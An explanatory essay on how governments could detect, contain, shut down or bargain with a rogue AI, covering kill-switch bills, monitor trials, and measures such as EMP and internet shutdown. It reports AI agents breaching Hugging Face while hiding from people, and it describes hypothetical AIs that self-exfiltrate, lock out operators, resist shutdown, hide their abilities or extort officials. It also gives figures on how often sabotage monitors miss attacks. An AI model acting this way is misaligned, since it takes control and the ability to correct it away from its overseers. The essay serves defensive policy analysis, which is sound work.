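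Australia plans to deal with AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. Open Forum warns that the government would probably treat them as cyber incidents, led by the cybersecurity minister. The Medicare intrusion fits this prediction, but it was a computer intrusion, so it doesn't show that the framework was wrong. Open Forum calls for a dedicated plan that says who can authorise measures such as restricting access to a model or isolating the computers it uses. Australia would also need working contacts in the United States, because many of the models and companies involved would be there.

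### What a plan for loss of control would contain

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fill this gap. It works through three emergencies: an AI escapes control, foreign actors steal model weights, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, a company lets an AI automate much of its research because it fears that a less cautious competitor will do so anyway. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. The AI wins the trust of other employees and helps its allies argue that the people calling for more safety should not have power. An official who called the company could therefore get sincere but contradictory answers from different people.

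Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline answered by people trained in AI emergencies, and government inspectors inside AI companies, like those in nuclear power stations. They also want an emergency unit, regular drills, and "triggers", which are conditions agreed in advance that would activate a plan without further debate about whether the situation was serious enough.

Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe later organised the problem into three stages:

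- **Detection.** Experts do not agree on which abilities or warning signs matter most. Governments depend on tests by the developers, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.
- **Escalation.** Somebody has to decide when an incident becomes an emergency, but developers' safety policies do not share a clear threshold. Somani and colleagues recommend written procedures, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers.
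- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. They may fail altogether if the AI has already gained control of substantial resources.

Because the stages depend on each other, late detection can make containment impossible, however well the government has prepared for it. Somani and colleagues therefore want better tracking of computing resources, since an escaped AI would need computers to run on.

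By late 2026, the United States had begun to carry out these recommendations. The October guidance defines a control incident and advises companies to run drills, but it leaves a common severity scale for future work. Officials therefore still have no agreed threshold for when to wake the President.

### Would ordinary cyber plans be enough?

Governments could reasonably object that they have enough plans already. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for policies that make society resilient under many possible futures, rather than drastic measures based on speculation about superintelligence. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI. On this view, money for a rogue AI plan might do more good if spent on ordinary cybersecurity.

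Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack offers some support, since the company stopped it as it would any other intrusion. The federal AI Action Plan takes a similar approach, with an instruction to incorporate AI incidents into "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

Writing another plan can also create a false sense of security. When criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware in 2022, the country already had a cybersecurity strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team. An audit had identified the ministry that later failed. But Costa Rica did not have enough money, an operational plan or an enforceable duty to report incidents, according to a Digital Cooperation Organisation report that Cyprus Mail describes. The response across ten institutions cost about 14 times what they had together spent on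 cybersecurity the year before.

Open Forum replies that a cyber plan would bring in the wrong people. An AI could teach someone to make a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a computer, and if a model copied itself to avoid shutdown, repairing one compromised machine would not solve the problem. The government would need developers who understood the model and data-centre operators who could find and isolate the computers running it. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, similarly finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. Officials should have contacts at those companies before a crisis begins.

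NIST seems to be choosing a compromise. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, it concluded that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when an incident involves AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering a revised guide with one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunctions. That is sensible because most of the work in either kind of emergency would be the same, such as keeping hospitals open. A short addition to the cyber plan could cover the rest, including whom to call at each developer, which data centres to isolate first and who may give the order.

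The resilience argument works only if governments prepare for unfamiliar threats. CISA's October 2026 strategy gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and focuses on the most important infrastructure and on removing known adversaries from it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. This may be a good use of limited money against hostile states, but Narayanan and Kapoor's approach requires general preparation, which would also be the most useful kind against an AI with no known motive.

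### Governing without trusted networks

Continuity-of-government plans, which countries developed during the Cold War, are meant to keep the state working after a disaster. They provide for successors if leaders die and for protected places from which the survivors can govern. They also assume that officials can talk to each other. A rogue AI might undermine that assumption even if everyone were alive and every telephone worked, because officials would not know whether the voice on the line was real.

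CISA plans to expand priority telephone service using mobile networks and commercial satellites, and to invest in encrypted systems for emergencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. These measures help when networks are overloaded or damaged, but they help less if an AI controls the equipment at either end, because encryption protects a message only while it travels. CISA also coordinates SHARES, a network of shortwave radio stations that can pass messages without telephone lines or the internet. But anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast on shortwave, so listeners still need to know who is speaking.

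Paper can replace computers for some work. When malware disabled the computers of Matanuska-Susitna Borough in Alaska in 2018, its staff brought typewriters out of storage and wrote receipts by hand. A national government could also deliver important orders by courier, but it could not run a modern payment system on paper for long.

Paper could also help authenticate orders. Suppose that, before any crisis, the Energy Department prints two identical lists of random codes. The Energy Secretary keeps one in a sealed envelope, and a grid control room keeps the other. To give an order, the Secretary reads out the next code, and both sides cross it off so that a recording of it can't be reused. A six-character code drawn from 32 letters and digits has 32⁶, or about 1.07 billion, possible values, so an impostor with one guess would almost certainly fail, however well it imitated the Secretary's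 voice.

But a genuine code doesn't prove that the order sent with it is genuine. An AI controlling the line could let the code through and change "disconnect site A" to "disconnect site B". To prevent this, the department could print a separate code for each order it might need, so that the code for site A does nothing at site B. The Secretary could then give only orders that had been planned in advance. An AI could also block the call or deceive the Secretary into authorizing the wrong order.

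Under the grid law, for example, an emergency is legally "declared" once the President has given the Secretary a written directive, according to the regulations in the eCFR. That document normally gives Congress and the courts a record to examine. If it arrived by email on a compromised network, the Secretary might have to confirm it with the President in person, or send someone trustworthy to do so, before issuing a lawful order.

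That could take hours, while intruders can spread in minutes. Governments could save time by authorising grid companies and data-centre operators in advance to disconnect certain equipment if they lost trusted contact with the authorities. But then an AI, or a person with a radio jammer, could cause a shutdown by blocking that contact.

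## Could the system be switched off?

People could almost certainly switch off an AI running in one known data centre if they acted before it copied itself elsewhere. Developers and legislators spent much of late 2026 on this problem. Nobody has a reliable way to switch off an AI whose copies have spread around the world, and the few researchers who have studied that problem found options that would do enormous damage and would probably fail.

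### Stopping an AI at its source

The most capable models run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. An operator can therefore stop the software, disconnect the building or cut its power. Stopping the software does the least damage, but it relies on controls that an AI might have tampered with. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Changing passwords would not protect the AI from a power cut, but cutting the power would also stop every other customer's work in the building and erase evidence held in the computers' working memory.

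Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them, so no single switch can stop one. A developer that hosts its own model can still withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did after the US government's order of June 2026. Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not check customers' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The withdrawal was easy in one respect, because the models were not resisting.

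Acting early would matter a great deal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would call for shutting down just two or three data centres, because an AI that had got beyond one building would probably have spread widely. Officials would then have to move abruptly from a local measure to a national one.

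### The shutdown systems developers were building

An AI monitor reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff to apparent danger. Since the Hugging Face attack, staff have had to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the confusion of 20 September, when a run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert. But 30 minutes is a long time, since criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's 2025 data took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

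OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company now knows what the attack looked like. The next one might look different, or involve agents that write down less of their plans.

Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Axios reports that in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks designed to test the monitoring, the monitors caught eight attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. On average, they therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks, depending on how often they caught those 12. An automatic shutdown can't respond to an attack that the monitor misses. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

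Other shutdown systems cut off something the agent needs. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to get into other systems. A customer can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The switch should work well against an office agent that can do nothing without those keys, but it would not affect a copy that had stolen different ones.

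In 2024, CNAS proposed building an off switch into advanced chips, which would need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. An AI on stolen or rented computers would then stop when the licence expired. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS found that they needed strengthening against determined attackers, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. The scheme would also take years to have much effect, because chips already in use have no such licence.

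### Robots, drones and vehicles

Shutting down a data centre would not necessarily stop a robot with its own onboard computer. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a way to shut down selected machines, and *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses how manufacturers could build this in.

Turning a machine off is not always safe. A cleaning robot can stop where it is, but a drone that lost power could fall on people below. Vermeer and his colleagues therefore suggest a wireless shutdown mode in which the machine's first priority is to avoid people, its second is to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third is to go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land should crash where it will not kill anyone.

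They also suggest that robots carry receivers for radio signals that mark places such as oil refineries as off limits. Robots could accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, which would make it harder to hijack a whole fleet over the air. But manufacturers couldn't send urgent fixes that way either.

A more serious problem with the wireless shutdown channel is that an AI that obtained the codes could use it to disable ambulances or delivery trucks. A shutdown signal also would not work on a machine whose receiver the AI had already disabled. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups raised the issue of how secure built-in switches are for this reason. Encryption would help, but thousands of police officers or fleet managers might need the keys in an emergency.

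A simpler precaution is to build robots that can't do much harm. A hacked vacuum cleaner is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid robot, and a machine without a powerful computer cannot run an advanced AI on board. But versatility also makes robots valuable. Vermeer and colleagues accept that broad bans would be hard to agree on, that manufacturers could design around them, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

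### Kill-switch bills

The leading American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that this includes stopping inference (running a trained model). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

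The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outside customers. The Hugging Face attack, the most famous breakout of the year, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

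One explanation is that the sponsors wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) before they knew about that breakout. The printed draft is dated 13 July, when the agents were still attacking Hugging Face. The bill became public two days after OpenAI admitted its role, and supporters cite the attack as a reason to pass it. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

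Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave the decision to use it to the developer. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The episode is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

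These bills give the switch to different people, which *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) identifies as a problem. The paper also argues that it remains unclear what a switch would turn off and when using it would be justified. The second question matters to businesses that rely on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt their work overnight. Small companies are especially exposed because they often depend on a single model and cannot afford alternatives.

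California Governor Gavin Newsom's plan would require AI developers to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. Independent experts would regularly check that a model could not prevent a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state could intervene if the developer failed to act. But the report behind the plan says it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026).

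### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer can switch off a model that customers reach through its servers, but not an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

Destroying every copy of the model would be practically impossible. A model with a trillion numbers stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The owner can leave the drive in a drawer, where no network search will find it. A government could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it. That would reduce the number of new copies, but it wouldn't affect the drive in the drawer or a server in a country that ignored the order.

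Running the model is harder to hide than storing it. A very large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity to work at a useful speed, so governments could focus on the data centres capable of running many copies. This would limit what a rogue AI could do even if a stored copy survived. But this approach becomes less effective as developers make capable models that run on cheaper machines.

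The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away might never earn $500 million from it, and one that did could still shut down only its own servers. A rogue AI built on an open-weight model also would not need to steal its weights.

### If the copies have already spread

In *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running. Models have improved considerably since then.

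Vermeer's RAND paper examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and the US government. He also supposes that such an AI might survive without human maintenance. He considers three responses the United States could conceivably carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and the use of other AI systems.

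These conditions rule out the measures most likely to work in a smaller crisis, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that depends on lengthy negotiation with other countries. Vermeer's pessimistic results therefore apply to the worst case. They don't show that governments would be helpless against a less capable AI or one caught early.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. The explosion itself would be too high to destroy buildings. The pulse creates a sudden voltage in wires and other conductors, which can burn out the components attached to them.

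At its strongest, the electromagnetic pulse has a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin many small components. A metal-clad building without windows would cut the field to a tenth, and the voltage to about 50. Large data centres may well have similar protection. Power lines are long and exposed, so they pick up much more energy. A pulse might therefore leave the AI's computers intact while cutting off electricity to the people fighting it. Losing the grid could still hurt the AI, but it might cope better than a city if it had its own generators.

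The area to cover is another problem. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is close to full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer works through an example in which the United States has to cover a tenth of the world's land, which measures about 150 million square kilometres:

150 million × 10% = 15 million square kilometres

15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

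The 10% figure is an assumption, and fewer explosions would be needed if weaker pulses were enough. On the same figures, covering all the world's land would take 1,500 explosions. The military would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. Other nuclear powers could mistake the first few for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate before the rest had gone off.

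Vermeer finds that an electromagnetic pulse attack would make sense only if it damaged enough electronics, if enough suitable weapons were available, if it hurt the AI more than humanity, and if other countries did not respond with nuclear weapons. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The first is also hard to test in practice without setting off a pulse.

If officials knew which sites the AI was running at, they could cut the power there and would have little need for a pulse attack. They would be most tempted to use the pulse when they didn't know, but then they would have to cover the largest area and would be least able to tell whether it had worked.

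### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies and prevent existing copies from working together. A shutdown would also interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and military communications. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, which makes it difficult to turn off deliberately.

Vermeer considers three routes:

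| Route | What the United States would have to control | What could keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Stop networks from directing traffic to one another | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | Smaller and private networks |
| Turn off the main address directory | 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States | Stored copies of the directory, and direct numerical addresses |
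| Disconnect the physical links | More than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

The first method relies on the way networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest companies all withdrew that information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But Washington would need to control companies in many countries at the same time, and automatic systems might reverse such an unusual change. A capable AI might also find a way to communicate through smaller networks.

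The United States could more easily switch off the internet's directory, the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, which exist as nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are American, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If the root servers were switched off, many lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the information. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses might be barely affected.

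Cutting physical links would be the most thorough approach and the least practical. Networks pass traffic to one another at exchange points, and a few large exchange points handle a disproportionate share. Disabling those and some undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. A complete shutdown would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, almost unanimous international agreement and a way to deal with the private links that large technology companies own.

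All three routes would slow an AI without removing it, because the copies would still be on the computers they had reached. But slowing it could give people time to find existing copies before new ones appeared. At 10 gigabits a second, an AI could send a one-terabyte set of weights to another computer in about 13 minutes. If the only remaining connection carried 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about nine days. A short instruction, such as an order to start an attack, would arrive almost at once even on the slow connection.

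If the internet were shut down, people would have to hunt for the AI's copies without it. They could prepare by keeping other means of communication and deciding in advance who would search which systems. Without that preparation, the shutdown could hamper the human response more than the AI.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. He groups the possibilities under "tool AI", meaning narrow AI systems with little or no freedom to act on their own.

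One proposal is a program that would compete with the rogue AI for processing power by copying itself from machine to machine and running pointless calculations. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, and they call it "digital vermin". The programs would have to change themselves to survive in different systems and avoid the rogue AI's defences. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

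The other version, a "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. It would need to be good at hacking and able to adapt as the rogue AI fought back. It would also have to remain under human control, and these requirements may be incompatible. A rogue AI could outpace a hunter that had to wait for a person to approve each step, but a hunter independent enough to keep up might become a second AI that people could not stop. The name "tool AI" is somewhat misleading for either version, since a program that spreads and changes itself has considerable freedom.

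The hunter might have much more computing power than the rogue AI, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal from scattered machines that other people were defending. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, the hunter could win despite its restrictions. But it would lose this advantage if the government had isolated those same data centres in case the rogue AI was inside them.

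The measures could also interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests that officials might use a hunter first, then restrict the internet, and keep electromagnetic pulses for last. A hunter needs the network to reach infected machines, so shutting down the internet first would slow the hunter as well as the rogue AI.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher doubts that they could stop an emergency quickly, because they don't immediately cut off the power or networks that a rogue AI needs. He would use them mainly to remove the AI's remaining copies after other measures had contained it.

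### When control is costly or impossible to regain

A government would need some way to match these measures to the danger. Gruetzemacher, who teaches at Wichita State University, begins with the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of lost control, which applies when regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. If control can still be regained, a government needs a plan for doing it. If it can't, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is preventing that situation beforehand.

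He divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, several AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. Automatic circuit breakers suit this problem because disconnecting the systems stops it. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately resists the people in charge, who then need to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

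For adversarial cases, the danger depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure:

| | Barely embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of self-copying agents, each unsophisticated but together hard to remove |
| More capable | An AI that has just escaped and still depends on identifiable computers | An AI that has prepared for shutdown attempts and may control money or machines |

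The mildest class of response disrupts at most a single data centre. The next restricts networks, groups of data centres and robots. The most severe shuts down power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

Officials might not know at first whether a case was accidental. Mistaking a deliberate case for an accident could be serious, because a circuit breaker is easy to reset, and doing so too early could release an AI that was only waiting. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't include a way to tell the two apart. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify, since the agents tried to hide from people but had apparently been pursuing a test score.

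He also suggests moving to a more severe response once the incident has caused roughly as much damage as the response would. This rule would prevent an overreaction to a small incident, but it could make officials wait too long, because past damage matters mainly as a clue to future damage. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $100 billion and stop the AI completely. The AI has already caused $10 billion in damage, and the total is doubling every day. Officials following the rule would act four days later, when the damage had reached $160 billion, for a total cost of $260 billion. Acting at once would have cost $110 billion.

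Even after a successful shutdown, it would be hard to decide when to turn things back on. Copies of the AI could lie dormant on ordinary devices and restart when the restrictions ended. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on removing the threat before restoring service. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" while people check them. Replacing the affected equipment would be more certain, but after a worldwide incident it could take years, and the public would demand electricity and telephones long before then.

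### Hardening infrastructure in advance

One of the two kinds of preparation Gruetzemacher proposes is making infrastructure harder for an AI to capture, so that people could regain control, though with heavy losses, where they otherwise never could. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a code from equipment under human control. Power stations could have physical switches that no hacker could override, and restarting a station could require two people to be present.

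The other kind makes a shutdown less harmful to the public. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if their country had enough food, medicine and backup power to live through it. Participants in Robot Insurgency asked how much harm their emergency measures would do, and a government could reduce that harm as well as estimate it. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. He finds, however, that no country has acted on their work.

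Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would expect such defences to fail against a superintelligence. It could study the defences, stay hidden until they no longer mattered and attack in ways that nobody had considered. Even human attackers have defeated strong precautions. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no direct internet connection. On this view, the priority should be to prevent such a system from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI available.

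Supporters of hardening reply that people don't have to outthink a superintelligence if they can make it face physical or mathematical limits. A computer can't run without power, however clever its software is, and intelligence doesn't help much in guessing a random key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an AI that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

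An AI would find it easier to persuade someone who already had the key, so Gruetzemacher wants designs that leave it only with methods that might fail. Suppose that five people must all agree before anyone can override a safety switch, and that an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. That is a small risk for one power station, but if the AI tried the same thing at 1,000 stations, it would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. The five people also might not decide independently, since one convincing forged order could deceive them all.

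Hardening therefore works best if losing one site doesn't mean losing the rest. It also has to be widespread, which would take a long time. Gruetzemacher argues hardening is politically easier than pausing AI development, because companies could keep building and selling their models. But the owners of power stations and robot factories would have to pay for equipment they hoped never to use, in every country where an AI might find a weak point. He admits it is unclear which organisation could manage the project. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, much of the work would probably be unfinished.

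The money might be well spent even if it never stopped a superintelligence. Jackson expects frequent accidents with ordinary AI agents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. People can't foresee every way failures will combine, and have little time to intervene once they do. Agents make these systems more complicated and can act faster than the people supervising them. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

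Jackson treats resilience as an economic advantage, because a country that loses less to AI accidents keeps more of the technology's benefits, even if a rival builds better models first. Being able to shut down a power station by hand would help staff deal with a malfunctioning agent, a criminal gang or a rogue AI of moderate ability. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still object to treating manual shutdown as a reason to build a superintelligence.

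## Could officials bargain with it, deter it or give way to it?

If officials could not switch off a rogue AI, they would have to change its behaviour or live with it. Both would be hard without knowing its goals. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the agents never communicated, so participants had to guess the agents' goals before recommending anything to the President. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. Those participants wanted to deter hostile states, but apparently did not ask for ways to deter the AI.

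### What a bargain needs

A bargain needs a channel for messages, something each side wants from the other, a way to check that both have done their part, and a reason for each to keep its promise. Officials could try to open a channel by publishing a message where agents would probably read it. If they got an answer, they would still have to find out how many copies of the AI the sender represented. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies behave like a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. But if some copies had changed or lost contact with the rest, a deal with one would not bind the others.

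Some promises are much easier to check than others. Officials could see whether the AI had restored a city's electricity, but not whether it had deleted every copy of itself. The AI could see whether a payment had arrived, but might not know whether officials were secretly preparing an attack.

Evidence on whether current AI agents keep promises is limited. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents in a simulated market promised one another money or products by email. The researchers could check 525 of these promises, and the agents kept about a third. Oddly, they kept 57% of the promises in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned, but only 31.5% of those in ordinary emails. The agents may have forgotten many of their promises, and they ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which are no longer the most capable.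 Even so, the results give officials little reason to assume that an AI will keep a promise just because it is a machine.

### Would threats work?

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which uses a threat to make an opponent act or stop something it has already begun. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way visibly and by some deadline. Officials would often need compellence against a rogue AI, because by the time they knew about it, it would probably have done something they wanted it to undo.

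Either kind of threat works only if the opponent understands it, believes it and cares about the threatened loss. A system with thousands of copies might not care about losing one. Officials who didn't know its goals could threaten to cut off its electricity and computing power, which it would need for almost any goal, but they would first have to find the computers it was using.

The opponent must also believe that it can avoid the punishment by complying, and this condition is the hardest to meet. Salib and Goldstein point out that a rogue AI already expects people to delete or retrain it if they can, so threatening it with either gives it no new reason to comply. Officials might do better by promising to store a surrendering AI's weights instead of deleting them, if the AI believed the promise.

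An AI might find it easier to threaten officials than they would to threaten it, because they care about things that are easy to identify, such as hospitals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could use them for extortion and brinkmanship. For example, an AI could program a water plant to shut down automatically if anyone disconnected a certain server. The threat would be credible because the shutdown would not depend on a later decision by the AI.

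Officials would also need to keep their discussions secret from the AI. If it could read their messages, it would know which threats were bluffs and the worst terms they would accept. If they met in rooms without networked devices, the AI would have to prepare for several possible responses.

### Why both sides might fight when both would lose

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so rational opponents should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why they sometimes fight anyway. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

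An example with invented numbers shows how the commitment problem works. Suppose a government and an AI are competing for a prize worth 1, such as control of a country's computers. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the government and 0.3 to the AI, after allowing for the damage and the risk of losing. A fight would waste the other 0.3. An even split would give each side 0.5, so both would prefer that to fighting.

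But suppose the AI is getting stronger and could later win 0.8 by force. It would then have no reason to accept less, so it can't credibly promise now to leave the government more than 0.2. The government can get 0.4 by fighting now, so it fights, even if the AI's offer of an even split is sincere.

The speed of the change also matters, because the government would keep its half until the AI was strong enough to demand more. If that period accounted for a fraction *w* of the prize's total value, the agreement would be worth this much to the government:

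0.5*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)

This exceeds 0.4 only if *w* is more than two-thirds. A government would therefore find it easier to make peace with an AI that needed decades to overtake it than with one that needed weeks. The same logic can lead an AI to attack early if it expects its developer to find a way to stop it soon, because its chances may never be better.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) expects both of Fearon's problems to be especially likely between people and AI. People struggle to measure what an AI can do and to interpret how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

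Testing may not tell officials how capable the AI is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a situation in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and can easily hide their abilities, all of them do so, including those with good intentions. An AI that is negotiating would instead exaggerate its strength, so officials could be left without a reliable estimate between test results that are too low and threats that are overstated.

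### The case for making deals

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. They begin with a game in which people and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) can each attack or leave the other alone. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
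| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

Giving the AI a legal right not to be deleted could make it obey, but a small change in the payoffs would defeat the plan. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but the right raised its payoff for obeying from 0 to 1,500 and reduced theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by attacking. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI would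 then attack.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. People could offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, for example, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract not to overthrow humanity would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it if the AI broke it. But many small trades could make peace worth more to the AI than a successful attack. If peace were worth 3,000 to each side and a one-sided attack were worth 5,000 to the attacker, trade that added 500 a year to each side would make peace worth more after four years, provided that the AI valued later gains as much as earlier ones. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would still prefer to attack.

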